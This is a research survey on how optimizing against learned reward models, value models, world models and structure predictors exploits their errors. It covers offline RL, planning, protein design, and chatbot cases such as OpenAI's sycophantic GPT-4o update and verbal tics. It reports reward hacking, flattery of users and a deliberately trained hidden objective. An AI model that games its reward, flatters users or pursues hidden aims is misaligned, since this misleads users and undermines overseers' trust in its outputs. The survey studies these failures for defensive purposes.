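Several of the language experiments measured quality with a second learned judge, which has errors of its own. Experiments in simulated robotics and in biology offer a cleaner test because researchers can measure the predictor's error directly. They can run a policy and measure its real score, or make a protein and see whether it folds, then compare the result with the prediction.

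### Value models and actions that nobody tried

A value model Q(s, a) predicts the total reward that will follow if an agent takes action a in state s. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ of, say, 0.99 per step. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, trains the value model on recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward r and the next state s′. Training moves the prediction for that step toward

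r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over all actions a′

The maximum includes actions that never appear in the data for s′. The network still estimates their values, and the maximum tends to select overestimates. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0 and the network's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will then average about 1.54. That error enters the target for the previous state and, through it, the targets for earlier states. If every state adds an error of this size and the discount factor is 0.99, the estimates settle at about 152 (0.99 × 1.54 / 0.01) instead of 0.

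An agent that keeps collecting data corrects its overestimates, because it tries the overrated action and gets less reward than predicted. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the standard strategy in that setting is to deliberately inflate uncertain values so that the agent explores. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed dataset, so it can't test the overrated action and the error remains.

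*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) reports experiments on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one, two agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same million steps, but only one chose the actions. The other did much worse in every trial. Training it on a million steps from an expert instead didn't help. The agent soon preferred actions that the expert had not taken, and its value estimates diverged.

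Their remedy was to train another network to propose actions like those in the data, and to use the value model to choose only among these, with small adjustments. In every test, this matched or beat the policy that had collected the data. The method works much like best-of-n. With one proposal and no adjustment, the agent imitates the data, and with unlimited proposals and adjustments, the method becomes ordinary Q-learning. On Atari games, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) again found that existing algorithms did worse than the policy that had collected the data.

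### Conservative value learning

Several groups then settled on what *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the pessimism principle: subtract a penalty from each value that is large where data are scarce, then optimize what remains. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built the pessimism into training by adding this term to the loss:

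α · [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) over recorded actions]

The first part lowers the values of all actions, and lowers the highest ones most. If a recorded action has a value of 1 and two untried actions have values of 1 and 5, about 96% of the downward push falls on the action with a value of 5. The second part raises the values of recorded actions, so that the agent still prefers actions the data support.

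Kumar and colleagues compared the value each method predicted for its own policy with the reward that policy earned. The table gives predicted minus true value for three Hopper datasets, where true values are at most a few hundred. BEAR is an earlier method that keeps the policy close to the data, and the ensembles use the lowest prediction from several value networks.

| Source of the data | Conservative Q-learning | BEAR | Ensemble of 2 | Ensemble of 20 |
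|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-trained agent | −7 | +4 | +26 trillion | +885,000 |
| Half-trained agent's training history | −11 | +1,399 | +15 million | +2,470 |
| Half-trained and expert agents | −43 | +66 | +3.7 million | +24,000 |

Even the lowest of twenty predictions was far too high, presumably because the networks learned from the same data and shared many errors.

The overestimates led to very poor policies. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an expert about 100, soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm with no safeguard for offline training, scored 0.7 on the Hopper expert data. Copying the actions in that data scored 109.0, and conservative Q-learning scored 109.9. Conservative Q-learning can also do much better than copying. On a mixture of random and expert data for a two-legged walker, it scored 91.1, compared with 0.7 for copying and 2.7 for the best of the other methods.

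The drawback is that good but unfamiliar actions also get lower value estimates. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warned that conservative Q-learning tends to underestimate values too much. Kumar and colleagues proved that the method's estimates are lower bounds, but their proof covers only models simpler than deep networks. The bound did hold in all three Hopper tests.

Conservative Q-learning is now in textbooks such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), and it still does well against overestimation. *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) compared several algorithms on a task with a true average value of −1.36. The algorithms generally overestimated this value, and conservative Q-learning's estimate was the closest.

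Researchers have recently questioned how much pessimism an agent needs. Suppose a dataset covers only one slot machine, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will play it forever, even if the machine beside it always pays. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) instead trains agents on many plausible models of the environment, with no penalty for unfamiliar actions. Such an agent briefly tries the second machine, then keeps playing whichever pays more.

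To control overestimation, Ni and colleagues simulated up to several hundred steps before relying on the value model. A discount factor (γ) of 0.99 shrinks an error in that model's prediction to 95% of its size after 5 simulated steps and to 0.7% after 500. Across 33 datasets, the method roughly matched the leading conservative algorithms, and it had the best results to date on seven. Versions with short simulations failed because they severely overestimated values. The method also stops a simulation when the predictions of its environment models differ too much, so it still avoids relying on predictions about unfamiliar situations.

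*Generalization in offline RL* (2026) argues that the pattern of pessimism matters more than its amount. In problems with symmetries, even extreme pessimism can be harmless if it treats equivalent situations alike. More data alone is not a reliable fix. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) used datasets up to 1,000 times larger than usual, and many existing methods still leveled off far below the maximum score. The paper attributes this mainly to the length of the tasks, since more steps give errors more chances to compound.

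### Planners that exploit a learned model of the environment

A world model is a network that predicts what will happen after each action. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained one on 10,000 rounds of random play in a version of the video game Doom where the player dodges fireballs. They then trained an agent entirely inside the model. In early runs, the agent found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which works in the real game.

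They added randomness to the model's predictions to make such tricks less reliable. Each score is the number of time steps survived, out of a maximum of 2,100.

| Randomness (temperature) | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the lowest setting, the agent was almost perfect in the model and slightly worse than random play in the game. The model's monsters never fired at that setting, whatever the agent did, so the agent had nothing to learn. This particular gap is therefore not good evidence of exploitation.

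Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, isolated the effect of the search. They had a planner use world models released by other groups to try to reach a goal. The planner draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to the goal, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats this 30 times. Tian and colleagues executed the plan after every round to see whether it actually reached the goal.

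In a navigation task with a wall, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. By round 30, the planner no longer solved 52% of the problems it had solved earlier. After 10 rounds, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidate plans carried over to their true costs. After 20 rounds, only 44% did, so the planner was by then selecting mostly on the model's errors.

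Seven of the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner failed on 14% to 68% of the problems they had previously solved, and the other six failed on at most 8%.

Much of the trouble in the wall task came from position labels in the training data that recorded half the movement visible in the images. The model therefore underestimated how far each action would go. Its error on ordinary validation data looked normal, but the planner exploited the mistake by choosing actions that were too large. After Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected labels, success rose to 82% and the share of lost problems fell to 5%. Correcting the data removed most of the adversarial inputs that the planner could reach.

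They also found a repair that didn't require changing the world model. A small network infers the total movement between two successive predicted states, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions don't add up to that movement. This raised success in the wall task from 39% to 76%. The model's own predicted cost was about as good as a coin toss at distinguishing failed plans from successful ones.

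Feedback from the environment also helped. When the planner stopped each search after 10 rounds and could plan again from wherever it ended up, it solved 88% of the wall problems by its second plan, and the repair added only one point. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) instead uses feedback during training, by correcting the planner's trajectories and retraining the world model on them.

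### Designing against a predictor fitted to past results

Engineers often have a list of past designs with their measured performance and want a better one, but new measurements are expensive. In offline model-based optimization, they fit a predictor to the list, search for the design with the highest predicted score, and test only that design. The review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "objective hacking" for exploiting the predictor's errors in unfamiliar regions. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) points out that the best designs usually lie in such regions, so a search confined to familiar regions can't find them.

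Brookes and colleagues (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, illustrate the danger of optimizing against a learned predictor with a one-variable example. Their predictor, trained on a small dataset, kept rising where the true function fell rapidly to zero. They fitted a generative model to trusted designs and shifted it toward high predicted scores while keeping designs unlike the trusted ones improbable. The generative model serves the same purpose as the original language model in a KL penalty.

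Trabucco and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, changed the predictor instead. During training, they started from known designs and followed the gradient of the predicted score for several steps, as an attacker would to find adversarial inputs. They then trained the predictor to score the resulting designs lower and the known designs higher. They modeled this method on conservative Q-learning.

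Many simulated tests of such methods have their own weakness because they use another learned predictor as the truth. *Overconfident Oracles* (2025) checked three predictors often used this way for a fluorescent protein. All three generalized poorly, and two were inaccurate even on their own training data.

In drug design, exploitation can be hard to tell from ordinary error. In 2019, Philipp Renz and colleagues searched for molecules that one predictor rated as active, then scored them with a control predictor trained on different data. The search raised the first score much more than the control score, which looked like exploitation. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin et al., 2022) repeated the comparison on existing molecules that neither predictor had seen. Even without a search, the control predictor gave lower scores to many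 of the molecules that the first one rated highly.

Most of the gap therefore existed before any search. Anyone who picks the top candidates by one noisy score should expect them to score lower on a second. However, *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* (2026) still lists a mismatch between the learned score and the real biological goal among the persistent failures of molecular design.

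### Proteins in the laboratory

AlphaFold2 is a network that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence and outputs a confidence score. In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) used it to design proteins. They started from random sequences and kept making changes that raised AlphaFold2's confidence that several copies would fold and join into a symmetric ring.

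Wicky and colleagues chose 150 designs with high confidence scores and tried to produce them in bacteria. Almost none gave a useful amount of soluble protein, and none of the few marginally soluble ones passed both tests of whether they had formed the right structure. The researchers suspected that the search had produced adversarial sequences, and compared them to the unrealistic images produced by optimizing against a classifier.

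They then kept the shapes but replaced the sequences, using a second network, ProteinMPNN, to generate 24 to 48 new ones for each shape. They used AlphaFold2 only to check the results. Of 96 redesigned proteins, 71 were produced in large amounts, with a median yield of 247 milligrams per liter of culture, up from 9. At least 21 formed the intended assembly. Seven crystal structures matched their designs to within a median of 0.6 ångströms, less than the width of an atom.

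So the search against AlphaFold2 had found workable shapes, and the errors were mostly in the sequences. An updated version of RoseTTAFold, another structure predictor, would have detected these errors, since it had low confidence in most of the original sequences but accepted almost all the redesigned ones. The amount of optimization probably mattered too, since the original search used AlphaFold2 to evaluate hundreds of sequences per design and the redesign only dozens.

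A smaller enzyme experiment, *Carving out a Glycoside Hydrolase Active Site* (2024), followed the same course more slowly. The original sequence and two first-round redesigns produced no detectable protein, but six of eight redesigns from later rounds produced detectable amounts.

Selecting designs with a learned predictor can work very well. Bennett and colleagues (*Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning*, 2023) used older, physics-based methods to design proteins that attach to a chosen target, then used AlphaFold2 or RoseTTAFold to discard unpromising ones. This filtering raised the success rate nearly tenfold. With the older methods alone, success rates were generally below 1%, according to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* (2026).

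BindCraft, which Martin Pacesa and colleagues published in 2025, goes further and optimizes directly against AlphaFold2. *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* (2026) describes its three stages:

1. Starting from a random sequence, BindCraft follows gradients through a version of AlphaFold2 trained on protein complexes, to raise its confidence that the new protein will bind the target.
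2. ProteinMPNN or a variant rewrites the parts of the sequence that don't touch the target.
3. A version of AlphaFold2 that has never seen complexes must also predict the binding, and the design must pass several other filters.

The review *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* (2026) cites the developers' reported laboratory success rates of 10% to 100%, depending on the target. The part that touches the target still has the amino acids that the gradient search chose, so heavy optimization against a learned predictor evidently can produce sequences that work. These rates apply to designs that passed the filters, so they don't show how many of the unfiltered designs would have failed.

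An independent test, *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* (2025), used BindCraft unmodified to design peptides, which are shorter than the proteins it was built to design. BindCraft produced strong binders for the cancer-related protein MDM2 and for one site on another protein, WDR5. None of its peptides for the PD-1/PD-L1 interface, a common target of cancer drugs, showed detectable binding.

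Structure predictors still make errors that a chemist would not. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) describes mutations that reverse the electric charge around a molecule and should drive it out of its binding site. The predictors left the molecule in place, with confidence almost as high as before the mutations.

### What carries over to reward models for language

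A frozen reward model and a fixed dataset both fail because the learner reaches behavior that the data don't cover and no new data correct the errors, as in the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues. In the wall task, the planner found a mistake within a few dozen rounds even though the validation error was normal, so developers who rely on accuracy tests may miss such mistakes.

The errors in the trillions arise because a value model trains on its own predictions, so they don't carry over to an ordinary reward model, which trains on fixed human comparisons. A reward model can still badly overrate an answer, but the error doesn't feed back into its training targets. A model judge that learns from the verdicts of its earlier versions would be more exposed to this feedback.

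Protein design can also tolerate a much higher failure rate than a chatbot can. A laboratory can test 96 proteins, keep the 21 that work and throw away the rest. A chatbot's users receive whatever the policy writes, so a chatbot that failed 78% of the time would be useless to them, and even rare failures matter.

Biologists can also check whether a designed protein dissolves, and a persuasive design can't change the result. People who judge text can make mistakes that a policy learns to exploit. Running a program's tests is more like the protein check, but most advice and essays are harder to check this way. Essays also have no obvious counterpart to the physical consistency that exposed bad plans in the wall task.

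A second predictor may also help less with language than with proteins. RoseTTAFold rejected most of AlphaFold2's adversarial sequences, even though both networks were trained on largely the same public protein structures. But Li and colleagues' attack strings transferred from a small language model to a much larger reward model. Both were Llama models, so a judge from a different model family might have been a better check.

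## Systematic biases in deployed models, and how they differ from adversarial inputs

OpenAI has described two cases in which rewards changed ChatGPT in ways it did not intend. In 2025 an update made it flatter its users, and over the following year successive models mentioned goblins increasingly often. The text was fluent in both cases, and training could produce it without reaching any strange outputs. These failures look like systematic biases, which appear on ordinary outputs, rather than adversarial inputs, which have to be searched for.

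Five questions help to separate the two:

- Does the error show on ordinary outputs?
- Do human raters make the same error?
- Do independently trained reward models make it?
- If the same raters labeled more outputs, including the offending ones, would the error go away?
- How much optimization does it take to expose the error?

Asking whether more labels would fix the error is often the most useful way to tell a systematic bias from an adversarial input. Raters who see a meaningless string will mark it down, and the reward model can learn from that. More labels won't correct a bias toward flattery if the raters like flattery, because they will keep rewarding it.

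### The goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

The words became still more common with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found a pattern. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin." On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of "goblin" as other responses did.

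The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. OpenAI doesn't say how it computed this reward, but a score for nerdy playfulness almost certainly came from a model.

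Training applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but the habit spread. As mentions rose with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI thinks that a feedback loop then helped. Some rewarded answers contained the tic, the model produced more of them, and developers reused its outputs as examples for later training. The examples used to train GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, and further checks turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

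OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered out training data with creature words. GPT-5.5 had already started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to its coding agent, Codex.

It is unclear whether human raters would have shared the preference. OpenAI calls a single "little goblin" harmless or even charming. The problem was the joke's repetition across thousands of answers, which a reward that scores one answer at a time can't detect.

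### The flattering GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28, which took about a day.

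OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The GPT‑4o update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to responses. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift toward flattery, because such feedback can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

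A small change in weights can cause this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering one 2 points above the honest one. The honest answer leads by 0.4 points when the weights are 80% and 20%, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 when they are 60% and 40%. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed only the new signal, so it is uncertain how much that signal contributed.

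The tests before release had mostly looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because users had responded well. A trial that measures approval is a poor check for flattery, because people tend to approve of being flattered. A model that wrote gibberish would have failed the same trial immediately. OpenAI has since said it will treat flattery as a reason to block a release, even when user trials look good.

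### Longer answers

The preference for long answers is older and easier to measure. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning on three kinds of task. Average answer length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on general questions, from 203 to 257 on technical questions, and from 59 to 94 in conversations.

To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, they compared answers of similar length from before and after training. Other improvements in the policy, which should raise rewards even among answers of similar length, made up 53% of the gain on technical questions, 27% in conversations and only 2% on general questions.

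They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length, and language models judged the results. On general questions, the policy trained on length alone beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training. In conversations, it won 64% of the time, compared with 63%. The judges may have favored length themselves, but that can't be the whole explanation, because choosing the longest of eight answers won only 48% of the time on general questions and 52% in conversations, and those answers were even longer. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, which led the policy to add descriptive detail.

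The human and automatic preferences behind these reward models favored longer answers only slightly, but the models' scores correlated strongly with length (0.55 to 0.72). The researchers balanced the data so that longer answers lost as often as they won. This removed the correlation on general and technical questions but only reduced it from 0.67 to 0.62 in conversations. Accuracy dropped by 7 to 9 percentage points on all three tasks, which suggests that the reward models had been relying on length for some of their correct predictions.

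Developers have since tried to remove the bias toward longer answers, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) audited five reward models, four of which were near the top of the RewardBench 2 ranking. The researchers took correct solutions to school mathematics problems and had a language model lengthen them from an average of 171 words to 477. Length affected all five reward models, but in different directions. An older model preferred correct solutions to wrong answers far more reliably when the solutions were wordy. Several of the newer models did so less reliably when the solutions were wordy, and sometimes chose a shorter wrong answer over a wordy correct one.

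Biases of this kind are easy to find without optimizing anything. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the pairs in RewardBench 2 for superficial patterns and found length and formatting cues without using a list of known biases. *RewardExplainer* (2026) needed only 50 scored pairs to identify six likely biases in one reward model, including one toward redundant elaboration and prestigious language.

### Agreement with the user

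Sycophancy is unwarranted flattery or agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), the first large study of its cause, analyzed 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared. It described each pair by 23 features and estimated how much each affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. However, the effect of any single feature on the probability of a response being chosen was at most about 6 percentage points, and people also favored truthful responses.

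They also used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model with which Anthropic had trained Claude 2. It scored a reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. But the researchers had chosen each agreeing reply as the best of 4,096 according to another reward model, so the 95% figure reflects heavy optimization as well as bias.

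Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. For example, Sharma and colleagues asked models to analyze a famous poem that the user had credited to the wrong poet. Choosing the best of 32 responses made the models repeat this mistake less often, but reinforcement learning made them repeat it more often.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) offer a way to predict whether optimization will increase or decrease sycophancy. For each prompt containing a false belief, they scored 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. Best-of-n made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, so the overall effect depends on the mix of prompts.

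They also proved that more data would not solve the problem. A reward model fitted to unlimited comparisons reproduces the raters' preferences, and if those preferences favor agreement on average, so will the reward model. The average is over the log odds of each choice, so a few very strong preferences for correction can outweigh many weak ones for agreement.

Current reward models still favor a user's wrong suggestion. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models then preferred the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B did so 31% of the time. It also preferred gibberish to GPT-5's answers, so one model can have both failures.

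The role of human raters is less certain than it seemed in 2023. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested whether people prefer agreement even when the user is wrong. In one of Anthropic's datasets, the preferred response was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where volunteers compare chatbots, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. It was often largest where the user was right.

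When users made false moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable response. This difference may depend partly on who rates the responses. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people favor agreement more when they judge replies to their own messages. Users do this in Chatbot Arena and when they give a thumbs up or down in ChatGPT.

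Flattery can also come from a judge's grading instructions or from information about the user in the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against a model judge whose instructions emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, unwarranted agreement was about 3 points higher than with instructions that downplayed those values. Across 14 finished models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised unwarranted agreement by 7 points with no further training.

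### Length, flattery and gibberish compared

| Question | Length preference | Flattery | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it show on ordinary outputs? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do raters share it? | Slightly | Sometimes, depending on the dataset | Almost certainly not |
| Do other reward models share it? | Yes, but some now prefer short answers | Yes, all five that Fein and colleagues tested | Both that Zhang and colleagues attacked, but through separate searches |
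| Would more labels from the same raters remove it? | No, but balancing them did on two tasks of three | No | Yes, for strings already found |
| How much optimization exposes it? | Very little | Very little | Thousands of prompts of training by a dedicated attacker |

Some failures are hard to classify as either systematic biases or adversarial inputs. A judge that accepts an empty opening phrase as a correct answer makes a mistake no rater would, but a policy can find it with very little optimization.

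### Whether the adversarial argument concerns the wrong error

Both of OpenAI's accounts describe biases. One could conclude that the argument about adversarial inputs addresses the wrong error, since chatbot users encounter padding, flattery and verbal tics rather than strings of random tokens. Flattery is an especially good example. Shapira and colleagues call it "a feature of the preference distribution," meaning that the reward model has correctly learned what raters like. If so, training against a reward model with no adversarial inputs would still produce a model that flatters.

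However, released models are a filtered sample. When Karpathy's model began to write "dhdhdhdh," or when Zhao and colleagues' policy stopped after an opening phrase, the people running the training could see something was wrong. The failures that reach the public are those that look acceptable to testers and trial users. The rarity of gibberish and empty answers in released models is therefore weak evidence that they are rare in training.

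The opposing view is that biases and adversarial inputs lie on a continuum, and that stronger optimization moves a policy further along it. The mathematical reason, according to Shapira and colleagues, is that average scores drive weak optimization, while a few extreme scores can drive strong optimization.

Suppose half of a model's replies agree with a user's false belief and half correct it. A reward model gives every correction a score of 1 and every agreeing reply a score of 0, except for 1 in 1,000 agreeing replies, which score 5. An audit of average scores would find that corrections score higher. Under the formula for the optimal policy with a KL penalty, agreement falls from 50% to 30% at a β of 1. But it rises to 76% at a β of 0.5 and to more than 99.9% at 0.25, because the policy then puts most of its probability on the rare agreeing replies that score 5.

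*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar progression, in which a policy trained against a fixed reward model comes to exploit features such as length, formatting and emojis. The garbled summaries from early work look like a later stage of the same process. But in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, longer training under a weak judge mostly produced more of the same mistakes rather than stranger outputs.

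The continuum describes how much optimization an error needs, which can vary separately from whether people share the error. Sharma and colleagues' agreeing replies were extreme selections, yet some of them still persuaded human raters. The newer reward models that reject a wordy correct solution make a common mistake, but few people checking the mathematics would make it.

A policy trained on descriptions of the biases may also need less optimization to exploit them. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents describing 52 fictional biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases. The model also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, so it had learned a general aim of scoring well with reward models.

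The experiment shows that a policy can exploit an error without being rewarded for it, though the researchers built this behavior deliberately and ordinary training might not produce it. Four teams then tried to discover what was unusual about the model. Three succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data.

### Which fix suits which failure

If raters would recognize an adversarial input, developers can have them label the outputs the policy has found. A KL penalty or stopping training earlier also helps if the original model rarely writes such outputs. Labels and a KL penalty do little against flattery, because raters may approve of it and the original model already produces it.

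When the raters share the error, the correction has to come from somewhere else. Developers can recruit different raters, change what they ask them, check facts separately or remove the reward that causes the trouble, as OpenAI did with the goblins. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from every reply that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

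λ = β · log(A / C)

where A is the average of exp(r/β) over the original model's agreeing replies and C is the same average over its corrections. If C is larger, no penalty is needed. In the example above, with a β of 0.5, a penalty of 0.57 points would bring agreement back from 76% to 50%. The method needs a detector that can recognize agreement with a false belief. Such a detector would probably be a learned model too, and the researchers warn that a policy could exploit its errors.

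Some biases belong to the reward model and not to the raters, and developers can remove a few of these directly. Fein and colleagues recorded a reward model's internal activity on wordy and concise answers and took the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, as a direction p. They then removed that direction from the activity h behind each score:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

The same method reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list. Applying all three corrections lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method did not work for flattery, because it weakened the reward models' preference for answers that agreed with the user both when the user was wrong and when the user was right. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also corrects biases at scoring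 time, for five style features, including length and number of paragraphs.

Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model against the same top-ranked Skywork reward model, with and without a penalty on length. The strongest penalty shortened responses from 204 to 170 tokens, but the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, both stayed at their original levels. Reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores, and a shorter answer has less room for hedging.

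An audit on ordinary outputs can miss this. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published correction that had cut the overall correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. Best-of-n compares answers to the same prompt, and in that comparison all four newer reward models favored shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, length had a stronger effect than before.

They also proved that identical audit results can come from a correction that works, one that moves the problem to another feature, and one that lowers true quality. The outcome depends on which policy developers train, so even perfect knowledge of the true reward on the audited outputs would not be enough to predict it. Among 30 published works, they found no method with enough reported evidence to rule out that the problem had moved to another feature. They recommend running best-of-n or reinforcement learning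 against the corrected reward model, starting from at least two different policies, and measuring accuracy, length, confidence and flattery in the resulting outputs.

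## Attempts to make a learned objective withstand optimization

Correcting known biases one at a time does not fix errors that nobody has identified. More general methods are meant to keep the reward model accurate on whatever the policy writes, or to limit the damage where it is wrong.

### Fresh labels

The oldest remedy is to keep asking people to compare the policy's current outputs, and to retrain the reward model on their answers.

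This works because the policy's behavior determines which errors get labels. Suppose each round of labeling covers 1,000 outputs. Raters probably won't see an exploit that appears in 1 of every 10,000 outputs. Once training has made it appear in half of them, raters will see it about 500 times, and the retrained reward model will score it lower. The policy then has to find a different error, which the next round can correct. If the reward model is frozen, the policy can keep using one good exploit for the rest of the run.

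The clearest test of continued labeling is still the Atari work of Ibarz and colleagues, who found lasting exploits only after feedback had stopped. Fresh labels don't remove errors that the raters share, such as the preference for copied sentences among Ziegler and colleagues' raters. The policy can also exploit a new error until the next round of labels arrives, and every round requires money and computing power.

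### Updating the reward model from the policy's internal states

Zixuan Huang and colleagues call full retraining at every step "computationally prohibitive" and propose an update that requires less computation, called R2M (Real-Time Aligned Reward Model). An ordinary reward model condenses a prompt and response into one list of numbers, and a small final layer converts that list into a score. R2M also gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy computes internally while processing the same text, which change as the policy changes. After each policy update, R2M retrains only the final layer and the component that reads the hidden states.

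They tested R2M with the same Skywork reward model that Zhang and colleagues fooled with gibberish. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 28.4% to 34.5%, and its answers became slightly shorter. On summaries, a smaller policy's win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. When the researchers replaced the hidden states with random noise, the AlpacaEval win rate was only 25.4%, so the hidden states carry useful information.

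However, R2M uses no new human labels. It takes several responses to a prompt, treats the highest-scoring one as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser, and trains the reward model to widen the gap between their scores. If a bad response already has the highest score, this makes the error worse. One comparison suggests this risk is real, since updating the final layer this way without the hidden states lowered the win rate on summaries from 75.3% to 66.9%, although it helped somewhat in conversations.

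R2M changes the reward model while the policy trains, but nothing ensures that the changes bring the model's scores closer to human judgment. Higher win rates also don't show how the updated reward model would score gibberish.

### Ensembles

An ensemble trains several reward models and combines their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to do this: taking the average, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. With made-up scores from five models, the three rules give:

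| Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer: 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bad answer that one model overrates: 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Bad answer that all overrate: 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The average still prefers the second answer to the good one. The other two rules reject it, but no rule can detect the third.

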